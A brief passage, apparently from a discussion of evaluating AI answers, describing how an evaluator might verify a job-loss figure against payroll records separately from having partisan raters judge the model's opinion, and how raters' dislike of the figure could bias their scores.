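An evaluator could also apply the measure only to the part of an answer it suits. She would check the figure of 500 lost jobs against payroll records and ask the two sides to rate only what the model says about whether the losses were worth it. But supporters who dislike the figure may mark down everything that follows it.
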